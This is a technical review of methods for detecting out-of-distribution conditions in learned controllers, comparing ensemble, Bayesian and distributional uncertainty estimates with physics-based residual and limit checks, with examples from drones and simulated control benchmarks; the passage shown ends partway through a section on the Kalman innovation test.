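# Detecting out-of-distribution actions from a learned controller with uncertainty estimates and dynamics checks

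## The controller, the monitor and what "out of distribution" means

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, trained to turn observations of a machine and its surroundings into actions. Researchers also call it a policy. Learned controllers fly drones, steer cars and move robot arms. Some are trained by imitation learning, which fits a network to an expert's recorded actions. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. In both cases, the controller learns from a finite amount of experience. Conditions unlike that experience are called out of distribution, or OOD, and a controller may act unpredictably in them.

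An OOD monitor is a second program that runs beside the controller and checks for out-of-distribution conditions. It can use statistical estimates of a model's uncertainty about an input, and it can check whether the machine's states and actions fit its physical dynamics. Each method misses some problems that the other catches, which is the reason to combine them. Experiments are needed to tell whether the combination works better than the better method alone, and the result depends a good deal on what has gone wrong with the machine.

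### The control loop

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a drone that delivers packages in a city as a running example. At time step $t$, the drone's sensors deliver an observation $s_t$, made up of camera images, position, speed and tilt. (Much of the literature calls $s_t$ the state, although sensors may report the true state imperfectly.) The controller maps $s_t$ to an action $a_t$, such as a speed for each rotor, and the actuators, which are the motors and rotors, carry it out. The plant, control engineers' word for the physical system under control, moves in response. The sensors then deliver the next observation $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. The record of one step, $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, is called a transition.

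At each step, the monitor reads this stream and computes a single number, the score $S_t$, which is higher when the data look more unusual. When $S_t \geq h$, where $h$ is a chosen threshold, the monitor alerts the control system, which may then hand over to a simpler or verified fallback controller. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) use a typical arrangement in the preprint *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They fit the monitor to normal runs, choose $h$ from other normal runs (the calibration data), and compute each $S_t$ only from information available by step $t+1$.

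Many OOD detection methods come from image classification, where the network's answer to one image has no effect on the next. A controller's actions, however, help determine its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that this violates the usual assumption in statistical learning that samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Suppose the drone's policy tilts it slightly too far in a crosswind, and it drifts to a position and speed that few training flights reached. The policy is less accurate there, so the next action is worse and the drone drifts further, which researchers call compounding error.

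*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, on some tasks with continuous states and actions, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed the best achievable error on the expert's own data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. This holds even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose actions stabilise that system and destabilise the other, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it faces. In a similar simulation, random inputs and no input at all produced larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but those errors did not accumulate, and both ended up doing better than every learned policy.

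The theorem describes a worst case. Plain imitation avoids the blow-up if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the same simulations. The standard way to address the cause, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises, is to run the learned policy, have the expert supply the right actions for the states the policy reaches, and retrain on the enlarged dataset.

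Because of the loop, a small deviation may grow into a large one, so it deserves the monitor's attention early. The loop also makes successive scores correlated. Ten high scores in a row may all stem from one displacement, so they are weaker evidence than ten from separate flights.

### Uncertainty and residuals

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more training data could reduce it. If no training flight took place with ice on the rotors, a model has little basis for predicting how the drone responds to commands in that condition. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system or its sensors, and more data does not remove it. Even after a thousand flights in gusty air, the exact effect of the next gust is unpredictable. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions mainly needs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A common estimate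 is the ensemble spread, which is how much the outputs of several separately trained models differ for the same input.

The physical evidence starts from a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can consist of equations of motion or of a network fitted to normal transitions. If $f(s_t, a_t)$ is the prediction, the residual is

$$e_t = s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t),$$

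the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. A monitor usually turns the size of this gap into its score. A large residual has more than one possible cause, though. As Mittag and colleagues note, the transition may be abnormal, or it may be a normal one that the model predicts badly, because the model is too small or because the same action can lead to several different outcomes.

The ensemble spread depends on the models' input, while the residual also depends on the outcome. This difference largely determines what each signal can detect.

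### Four ways for a flight to depart from its training

A drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images receives unfamiliar observations when it flies at night. A measure of how far the image lies from the training images can detect this immediately, and so can a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A physics check may miss it, because darkness does not change how the drone responds to its rotors. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a standing weakness of detectors that check only for changed transitions. Some sensor faults, however, can't be detected from single states. If observations arrive several steps late, for example, each one is still an ordinary state, so a monitor can detect the delay only by comparing the observation with recent actions or with the course of the flight.

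An action can be unusual even when the observation is familiar. The drone hovers in daylight, as it did in thousands of training steps, and the policy commands full power. A monitor that reads only observations cannot detect this, because the observation is normal. The pair of state and action is unfamiliar, so ensemble members that take both as input may well give scattered predictions. The residual may stay small, because the drone climbs as predicted if the equations of motion hold at full power.

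The statistical signal can fail here too. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes learned dynamics models whose predictions respond too weakly to the action. Given an action with no support in the training data, such a model predicts a next state much like those in the demonstrations. The prediction is badly wrong, but a score computed from it stays low, so the action passes the check and the error appears only in the actual outcome.

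*A familiar state and action can produce an unexpected result.* For example, the policy sends an ordinary command to a hovering drone, but the drone slips sideways because a rotor blade has cracked or a gust has hit it. Because the input is ordinary, models that learned from the same undamaged flights will tend to agree closely on the same wrong prediction. The residual is the natural signal for this case. Uncertainty rises only if the drone later reaches an unfamiliar state.

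The executed action can differ from the commanded one, for example when a motor sticks at an earlier speed while the policy continues to send new commands. In the experiments of Mittag and colleagues, the monitor receives only the commands, as it would on a machine whose standard logs omit what the actuators did. A residual computed from the command grows once the difference affects the motion. If the motors report their speed, comparing it with the command is an easier test. This requires no dynamics model, and a mismatch points to the actuator as the source of the fault.

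Without such reports, a stuck motor and a gust can look the same, so telling them apart in practice depends mostly on the instrumentation. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) even simulates wind by tampering with actions. In tasks with discrete commands, it replaces a share of the left or right commands with no action and reinforces the opposite direction.

The loop also makes the four cases harder to tell apart over time. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) made the engine command stick in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and tested eight detectors. The best one estimated how common each state is in normal runs, rather than using a dynamics model, because repeated wrong actions soon pushed the craft into rare states. A fault that begins in an actuator can therefore appear to the monitor some steps later as an unfamiliar observation.

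### What counts as a detection

Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as OOD. Sinha and colleagues observe that there is no generally accepted definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit. Danesh and Fern frame the problem as a change in the dynamics, though their test set also includes sensor faults. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates sensory anomalies, which change what the controller observes but not the physics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition probabilities. A smudge on the drone's lens is sensory, and a change in gravity is semantic. Mittag and colleagues take the broadest view and count a departure from training in any part of the loop as OOD.

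Prashant and colleagues distinguish reaching a state that training rarely covered from running in an environment whose transition probabilities have changed, and they want one test for both. Their test measures how likely the observed transition was under the training dynamics. If the transition was likely, they label the step in-distribution even when an uncertainty estimate is high. So if the drone enters a rarely visited corner of its flight area and behaves exactly as expected there, an alert is false by their rule but correct under a definition of OOD based on unfamiliar states.

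The usual measure of detector quality depends on which steps are labeled anomalous. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that compares each observed next state with the predictions of learned dynamics models. Its AUROC was 0.608 when they made every change of state 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when they made the changes 2.2 times as large as normal. AUROC involves no threshold, so it doesn't measure how soon an alert comes. Relabeling the steps changes the AUROC even if the detector's scores stay the same, so figures from papers that define OOD differently can look comparable when they are not.

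### Out of distribution is not the same as unsafe

A controller can act safely on OOD inputs. For example, a drone trained over streets and lawns might deliver its package without trouble on its first flight over a snow-covered park, even though the images are OOD. Experiments contain many such cases. Danesh and Fern chose anomalies that would not make the controller fail soon afterwards. When they added noise to LunarLander's sensors, the policy's average reward fell only from 213.5 to 185.8.

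An action can also be unsafe while in distribution. A drone whose training never penalised passing close to people might brush past a pedestrian in a state it has often met, using an action it has often taken, with a result that the dynamics model predicts to the centimetre. Neither the uncertainty nor the residual should rise. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can also predict badly on rare inputs even when the deployment and training distributions are identical, because a finite data set held few examples of them.

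*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) concludes that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs. In its experiments on standard data sets, comparing monitors by OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to aviation and separates three monitoring tasks. The first is checking the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as geography or time of day. The second is checking for inputs unlike the training data, and the third is checking for inputs on which the particular model fails, even if they look ordinary. The paper's application is recognizing runways in images, where a wrong output is fairly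 easy to define. A wrong output is harder to define in control, since a poor action may do no harm for many steps. That is one reason why monitors for controllers still use OOD signals as a stand-in for danger, and why an alert is better read as a sign of something unfamiliar than as a warning of an imminent crash.

### Checks before an action and checks after it

Before the drone executes $a_t$, the monitor has access to $s_t$ and $a_t$. It can measure how far the observation lies from the training data, compare the action with those taken in similar states, and compute the ensemble spread for the pair. It can also run the dynamics model one step ahead and check whether the predicted state is familiar and within the drone's physical limits. An alert at this point can stop the action, but these checks all rely on predictions, which are least reliable for the actions that most need checking.

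The monitor cannot compute the residual until it observes $s_{t+1}$, so a cracked rotor or a gust affects at least one step before it shows in the residual, however good the model. More generally, Danesh and Fern note that a monitor that compares observations with predictions made $\Delta$ steps earlier cannot detect the start of an anomaly in less than $\Delta$ steps. In their tests, longer horizons helped with slow sensor drift, which barely shows from one step to the next, but averaged over all the anomalies, horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps performed about equally well.

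A monitor that checks an action after it has been executed can still intervene before the next one. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much room the machine has left. A drone that begins to slip at an altitude of fifty metres can usually recover after a few bad steps, but one that is a metre from a wall may not.

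## Estimating the model's uncertainty

Before an action, a monitor runs checks that depend on a model's predictions, so it needs an estimate of how reliable those predictions are. An ordinary network doesn't provide one. Given a drone's state and a command, for example, it returns a single predicted climb speed, whether its training data included a thousand similar cases or none. Researchers estimate uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their predictions, approximating a probability distribution over one network's weights, or training a network to output a distribution instead of a single value.

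### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of $K$ models that differ in their starting weights, their training data or both. A deep ensemble consists of $K$ networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In a bootstrap ensemble, each model also trains on its own random sample of the data. At run time, every member receives the same input, and the monitor computes the mean and spread of the $K$ outputs. Training makes the members' outputs similar where data are plentiful, but where there are no data, the outputs depend more on the starting weights and so tend to differ.

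In robotics each member often outputs a distribution rather than a single number. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, trained networks that take a vehicle's state and action and return a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for its motion. The training loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds a penalty for large variances, so a network does best by predicting a wide distribution only where outcomes really scatter. The law of total variance then splits the ensemble's total variance into two parts:

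$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the average noise that the members predict, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their mean predictions, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five models predict a drone's climb speed in metres per second, once in gusty air, which the training data covered well, and once with ice on the rotors, which it didn't cover.

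| | Familiar gusts | Unfamiliar ice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 |
| Predicted noise variances | 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Average noise variance (aleatoric) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Total variance | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The mean prediction is 2.0 in both cases and the total variance is the same, so a monitor that reads only the total cannot tell the gusts from the ice. (Some programs divide the second sum by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which turns 0.50 into 0.625. The choice does no harm as long as the threshold comes from the same formula.)

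Kim and colleagues point out that a common shortcut mixes the two kinds of uncertainty: drawing one sample from each ensemble member's distribution and taking the variance of the samples. To decide where a robot should gather more data, they instead measured how much the members' whole distributions differ. To decide where a trained robot should avoid going, they deliberately used the mixed variance, since a very noisy situation is dangerous even if it is familiar. According to *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), Everett and colleagues found in 2022 that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty worked far better than total uncertainty for OOD detection.

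An ensemble of $K$ networks requires $K$ training runs, storage for all $K$ networks, and $K$ evaluations at every control step. Running the networks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Small ensembles seem to be enough. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 5, 7 or 10 networks in its experiments and found no appreciable gain from using more than 10.

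### Bayesian approximations

Bayesian methods start from one network and treat its weights $w$ as uncertain. The training data $D$ determine a posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well, and the prediction averages over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

If many settings of the weights fit the data but give different outputs for input $x$, the predictive distribution is wide. The integral over the weights is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so engineers approximate it.

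Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest approximation to add. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at run time, passes the same input through the network perhaps 10 to 80 times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. It needs only one training run and one stored network, but many evaluations per control step. The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. If the rate is fixed, dropout keeps scattering the predictions no matter how much data the network was trained on. Concrete dropout addresses this by learning a separate rate for each layer during training. Even so, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout as often underestimating epistemic uncertainty because it can represent only crude distributions over weights.

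The Laplace approximation works on a network that is already trained. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values, with a width that depends on the curvature of the training loss. If a small change in a weight makes the loss much worse, the data constrain that weight tightly and its distribution is narrow. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so practical versions usually cover only the last layer. The Gaussian also describes only the region around one solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different ones.

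A Gaussian process dispenses with weights. It predicts by comparing the input with the training inputs through a kernel, a function that measures similarity. With the common kernel $\sigma_f^2\, e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ is a length scale, and with a single noise-free training point, the predictive variance at distance $r$ from that point is

$$\sigma_f^2\,\bigl(1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\bigr).$$

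With a single training point, a Gaussian process's predictive variance is zero at that point, 63% of its maximum one length scale away and 98% two length scales away. The uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data by construction, which is not true of ensembles or dropout. However, the computation needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training points. Deep kernel learning reduces this computation by using a network to turn the input into a short list of features, which the Gaussian process compares with a small set of learned reference points. One evaluation then gives both the prediction and its uncertainty.

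However, the network can undo this advantage. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA preprint, notes that if the network maps an unfamiliar input onto the same features as training inputs, the Gaussian process can't tell them apart and its variance stays low. Researchers call this feature collapse.

### Distributional models

Distributional models take the same input but describe the possible outcomes, usually in one evaluation. The simplest returns a mean and a variance, like a single member of the ensemble above. Another kind returns quantiles, such as the values that the climb speed should stay below 5% and 95% of the time. To learn the 95% quantile, training penalizes an outcome above the prediction 19 times as much as one the same distance below it. This pushes the prediction up until about one outcome in twenty exceeds it.

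A wide predicted distribution of this kind does not necessarily mean that the input is unfamiliar. In the gusts above, the model has learned from many examples that climb speed varies, so its wide prediction is correct. A single network can also make a narrow prediction for an unfamiliar input, because nothing in training requires it to widen its prediction for inputs it never received. The networks predict little noise for the iced rotors only because they have extrapolated from flights without ice.

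Whether variability counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model and its inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the division a modelling convention in their preprint survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. If engineers add a wind sensor to the drone, for example, some of what looked like noise becomes predictable. Tangsali and colleagues meet a related problem in deterministic simulations, which contain no physical noise. Their Gaussian process model still learns a noise term, which they interpret as a measure of what the model fails to reproduce.

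Evidential networks try to output both kinds of uncertainty at once. For a single quantity, the network returns four numbers that define a distribution over possible Gaussians. Three of them, usually written $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)} .$$

Here $\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary observations supporting the predicted mean. The gusts in the table correspond to $\nu = 25$ and the ice to $\nu = 0.04$. In the basic version, $\nu$ is an output of the network, so for an unfamiliar input it is extrapolated like any other output.

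A density model, which estimates how common an input is in the training data, offers a firmer basis for the count. A normalizing flow, for example, learns an invertible transformation between the data and a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. It calculates an input's density from the input's position in the simple distribution and how much the transformation stretches space there. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022) tested a posterior network, an evidential design that makes the count $n$ proportional to such a density. It mixes the network's output, with weight $n$, with a vague prior of weight 1. At $n = 99$ the prior contributes 1% of the mixture, and at $n = 0.01$ it contributes 99%, so the prediction becomes vague where training data are sparse. A monitor can also use a density model alone, scoring each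 input by its rarity without predicting what happens next.

### Policy, value function or dynamics model

A designer can apply any of these estimators to different parts of a control system, and that choice determines whether the estimate can depend on the action.

Uncertainty about a policy's output depends on the observation alone. In *When to ASK* (2026), for instance, the estimate is the variance of a policy's action probabilities over repeated dropout passes. It can reveal that the policy has no settled answer in a strange state. If the policy commands full power in an ordinary hover and every pass gives the same command, the estimate stays low. (Policies that generate whole sequences of actions from images and instructions need other measures, which a later section covers.)

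Some reinforcement-learning systems learn an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Uncertainty about $Q$ can differ between actions, and the monitor can estimate it using a network that the controller already uses. But the training targets for $Q$ are partly predictions, which change as the controller improves. Because $Q$ predicts reward, two actions with very different physical effects can also have similar values. If a value function takes only the state as input, its uncertainty is the same for every action in that state.

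A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its training targets are recorded next states, which stay fixed during training. Because the action is an input, the spread of an ensemble's predictions can increase for an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, provided the models have learned to depend on the action. Mittag and colleagues define the ensemble detector in their benchmark framework this way, using bootstrapped next-state predictors. They describe the spread as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score.

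Charpentier and colleagues disturbed states, actions and transitions, and found that disturbed actions were the hardest for their uncertainty estimates to handle. None of their models had a guarantee for that case. In the two designs with the best results, the network takes only the state as input and has a separate output for each available action. A disturbed action is therefore not a new input to the network, which may explain the difficulty.

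### Ensembles against dropout, 2019 to 2022

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of ensemble and dropout estimates of a value function's uncertainty. The controller learned to cross a 12-by-4 grid from the left half to a goal in the right half, and the OOD test swapped the two halves. To save computation, the ensemble used ten output heads on shared layers, with each training example visible to a random 20% of the heads. Its uncertainty fell in the training layout as the controller learned, and was higher in the mirrored layout throughout the 10,000 training episodes. With ordinary and concrete dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored layout early on, but the order later reversed, so the performance of a dropout-based monitor would have depended on when training stopped.

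In a follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) introduced a detector named UBOOD. It raises an alert when the uncertainty of the chosen action exceeds the training average by more than one standard deviation. To test it, they moved the start and goal positions of a gridworld, and the landing pad in LunarLander, step by step away from their training positions. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of out-of-distribution samples that cause an alert).

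In the gridworld, the ensemble versions scored from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for a large one. Concrete dropout ranged from 0.020 to 0.738, with no visible relation to the size of the shift. In LunarLander, the best ensemble version reached 0.903, while concrete dropout stayed between 0.280 and 0.484, even with 40 or 80 passes. Sedlmeier and colleagues concluded that ensembles detected OOD situations reliably and that concrete dropout did not.

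The results for large shifts support this well, but those for small shifts support it less. If OOD and normal samples were equally common, a detector that alerts on every sample would have an F1 score of 0.667, so 0.674 may be little better than no detection. The threshold is also loose. If the scores for normal samples follow a bell curve, about 16% of them exceed it.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead altered physical quantities such as gravity and mass in two simulated balancing tasks, cartpole and pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They also tested DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. The best AUROC on cartpole was 0.993 for the ensemble, 0.992 for DropConnect and 0.780 for dropout, but each score comes from a different change to the task. They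 report both the ensemble and DropConnect for only one change, a pole four times the normal length, and the averages over five trials were nearly equal (0.883 and 0.880). In Pong the ensemble had the higher best score on 7 of 11 corruptions, with its clearest lead on blurred images.

On the pendulum the order changed, with dropout averaging up to 0.684 and the ensemble about 0.60. The cause is uncertain because the pendulum task used a different training algorithm and measured the spread on the policy's action, whereas the other two tasks measured it on $Q$ values. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro still judged ensembles best overall, partly because the ensembles' results varied least between trials.

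Charpentier and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They used dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and a posterior network to estimate the value function's uncertainty in cartpole, LunarLander and Acrobot (a simulated two-link pendulum). Their main OOD test replaced every observation with random noise. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network distinguished the noise from normal states very well, while the ensemble and dropout did poorly. During training, only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell as data accumulated.

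These results are hard to reconcile with UBOOD's. UBOOD's OOD states were possible situations with objects in new places, whereas pure noise does not resemble any situation. UBOOD's heads also shared most of their layers, while Charpentier and colleagues trained each network separately. None of these experiments tested such differences one at a time.

### Whether the ranking still holds

The most direct recent test comes from fluid simulation, with no controller involved. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network to stand in for an expensive simulation of flow past a cylinder. Then they gave it flow from a region outside the training area, a simple steady flow between two plates (Couette flow), and random numbers. The first version of the network only compressed and reconstructed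 the flow. These are its AUROC values:

| Method | New region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

Ensembles again beat dropout by a wide margin, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to dropout because Ebert and colleagues set its rate at 0.001 to protect accuracy, which leaves almost no randomness to measure. The Laplace value for Couette flow (about 0.04 in the paper's text) is far below chance because the method consistently assigned lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar flow than to the normal one.

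When Ebert and colleagues added a second network to predict the flow over time, the ensemble's score dropped to between 0.541 and 0.720, while the Gaussian process stayed at 1.000 and the evidential network rose to at least 0.964. They attribute the ensemble's drop to a training shortcut in which every second-stage network learned from the output of the same first-stage network and then received input from a different one. The Gaussian process had an advantage because the search for its settings favoured those that best separated normal from OOD data. An engineer who does not know in advance what will go wrong has no OOD data to tune on. The Gaussian process and the evidential network both ran faster than the ensemble, but the evidential network made the largest prediction errors.

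Tangsali and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, concrete dropout and ensembles on car aerodynamics, airflow over wings and crash simulations. On the car data, where they ran all three, each method generally gave higher uncertainty where the prediction errors were larger. The ranking of the methods depended on the data set and the measure of quality. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard for uncertainty quality, mainly in classification. But for OOD detection, they put some single-network methods that measure distance from the training data in the top tier, and these need much less computation.

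Ensembles therefore still outperform dropout in most tests, with the pendulum as the main exception, but they are no longer clearly the best method. Recent evidence on controllers is more limited and less favorable to ensembles. In a separate preprint by Mittag and colleagues, ensemble disagreement in the video game Breakout detected slow drift with an AUROC of 0.772 but was near chance for delayed observations (0.487) and for dynamics that changed with the action (0.519).

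### Agreement on a wrong prediction

As in the case of the cracked rotor blade, an ensemble's members can agree and all be wrong, because they share their training data and usually their design. If $y$ is the true outcome, each member's prediction is $\mu_k = y + b + d_k$, where $b$ is the error common to all of them and the individual deviations $d_k$ add up to zero. The average squared error is then

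$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k - y)^2 = b^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} d_k^2 .$$

The spread is the second term only. Extra members estimate that term more precisely but reveal nothing about $b$.

Suppose the five models give their tightly grouped predictions of about 2.0 metres per second, but the cracked blade holds the true climb speed to 0.5. The common error is 1.5, more than ten times the standard deviation of the predictions, which is 0.14. (A later section describes a score that divides the residual by the spread and would be very large here.)

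*Position* (2025) demonstrates the problem on artificial data with almost no noise. A deep ensemble with a systematic error gave low epistemic uncertainty where it was wrong, and its aleatoric estimate rose to account for the error. A monitor that ignores the aleatoric estimate would have missed the only sign of the error.

One remedy is to make the ensemble members more diverse by giving them different data samples, starting weights or designs, but the measured benefit is modest. UBOOD's results were similar whether each head trained on 70% of the examples or on all of them. Diversity unrelated to the input can even make detection worse. The mismatched networks of Ebert and colleagues disagreed because of how they were paired, and in the flow test this lowered the ensemble's AUROC for the new region from 0.952 to 0.541.

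Prior functions make the ensemble members differ, and training should remove those differences only where there are data. Each member's output is usually the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the data, which cancels the random part there. Elsewhere, nothing forces the two to cancel, so the members continue to differ. In the 2019 gridworld, prior functions widened the gap in uncertainty between the normal and mirrored layouts. In the LunarLander tests, the versions with prior functions were the best overall and produced the F1 score of 0.903.

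Distance-aware features aim to prevent feature collapse. Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, predicted how far the magnet coils of a fusion reactor bend, using a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. During training they penalised violations of

$$0.75\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \le 1.25\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert ,$$

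where $h$ is the last hidden layer. The left-hand side keeps inputs that are far apart from landing on nearly the same features. Because this is a penalty and not a hard limit, the network can still break it in places. The gain they report is in prediction accuracy. Averaging several continually updated models reduced the error by about 6% compared with one such model, and giving more weight to the models with lower uncertainty reduced it by about 10%.

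The best evidence that distance-based methods work for detection still comes from the results of Charpentier and colleagues on noise and of Ebert and colleagues on flow. These methods also raise alerts for inputs that are far from the data but easy to predict. For example, the Gaussian process used by Ebert and colleagues scored the simple Couette flow as more unusual than random numbers. Distance-based methods also cannot detect the cracked rotor, because the input in that case is ordinary.

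## Checking states and actions against the physical dynamics

A drone with a cracked rotor blade receives ordinary inputs but moves abnormally, so the monitor has to check the motion. Such checks differ in how much they assume. A limit on motor speed comes from a data sheet, but predicting whether the drone can stay near its training data for the rest of a flight requires a model of both the drone and the data. Checks that assume more can detect subtler problems, but they can also be wrong in more ways.

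### Fixed limits

The simplest check compares each command with the actuator's range and the largest change the actuator can make in one step. A motor with a top speed of 8,000 revolutions per minute cannot carry out a command for 9,000. If it needs half a second to reach full speed, it also cannot carry out a command to do so in a hundredth of a second.

A path is kinematically feasible if a machine with the given geometry could follow it. A car cannot move sideways, and its tightest turn has a radius of roughly $W/\tan\delta$, where $W$ is the distance between its axles and $\delta$ is its largest steering angle. With $W = 2.7$ metres and $\delta = 35°$, the radius is 3.9 metres, so the car cannot follow a plan with a tighter turn. Forces impose similar limits. A drone that holds its altitude at tilt $\theta$ accelerates sideways at about $g\tan\theta$, which is 5.7 m/s² at 30 degrees.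 If 30 degrees is its maximum tilt, it cannot gain 1 m/s of sideways speed in a tenth of a second while holding its altitude. The preprint *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) cites CommonRoad, which tests planned drives for collisions, for leaving the road and for kinematic feasibility under a given vehicle model.

These limits require no training data, and an alert has a clear meaning. But the limits have to be wide enough for everything the machine does, so they miss most unusual behaviour. For example, full power in an ordinary hover is unusual but within the motors' range.

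When no data sheet gives a limit, an engineer can derive one from normal runs. An example is Or's check for PushT, a task in which a controller moves a round pusher across a table to slide a block into place. He took the differences between successive positions, then the differences between those, up to the third order. The reference for each order was 1.25 times the 99.5th percentile of the training differences, and the score was the largest ratio of an observed difference to its reference. When he edited recorded runs to make them inconsistent, this score separated them from normal runs with an AUROC of only 0.592, compared with 0.982 for a check that used a dynamics model to compare the positions with the commands. Two of his six kinds of edit changed only the commands, so the positions in those runs stayed normal.

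He also proved that if each step is limited to a distance $c$, adding a limit of $nc$ on the displacement over $n$ steps cannot cause any new alerts, because $n$ steps that each stay within $c$ cannot cover more than $nc$ in total.

### The innovation test

Even a good prediction misses slightly because of noise, so a residual test needs a way to decide how large a miss is abnormal. The classical answer comes from the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state with a linear model and then corrects the prediction with the next measurement, weighting each by its uncertainty. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set it out for a system

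$$x_{t+1} = Fx_t + Ga_t + v_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + \eta_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the true state, $y_t$ is the sensor reading, and $v_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random noise. If $\hat x_t$ is the predicted state, the residual is $e_t = y_t - C\hat x_t$, which control engineers call the innovation. Its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = CPC^{\mathsf T} + R ,$$

where $P$ is the covariance of the error in the predicted state and $R$ is that of the sensor noise.

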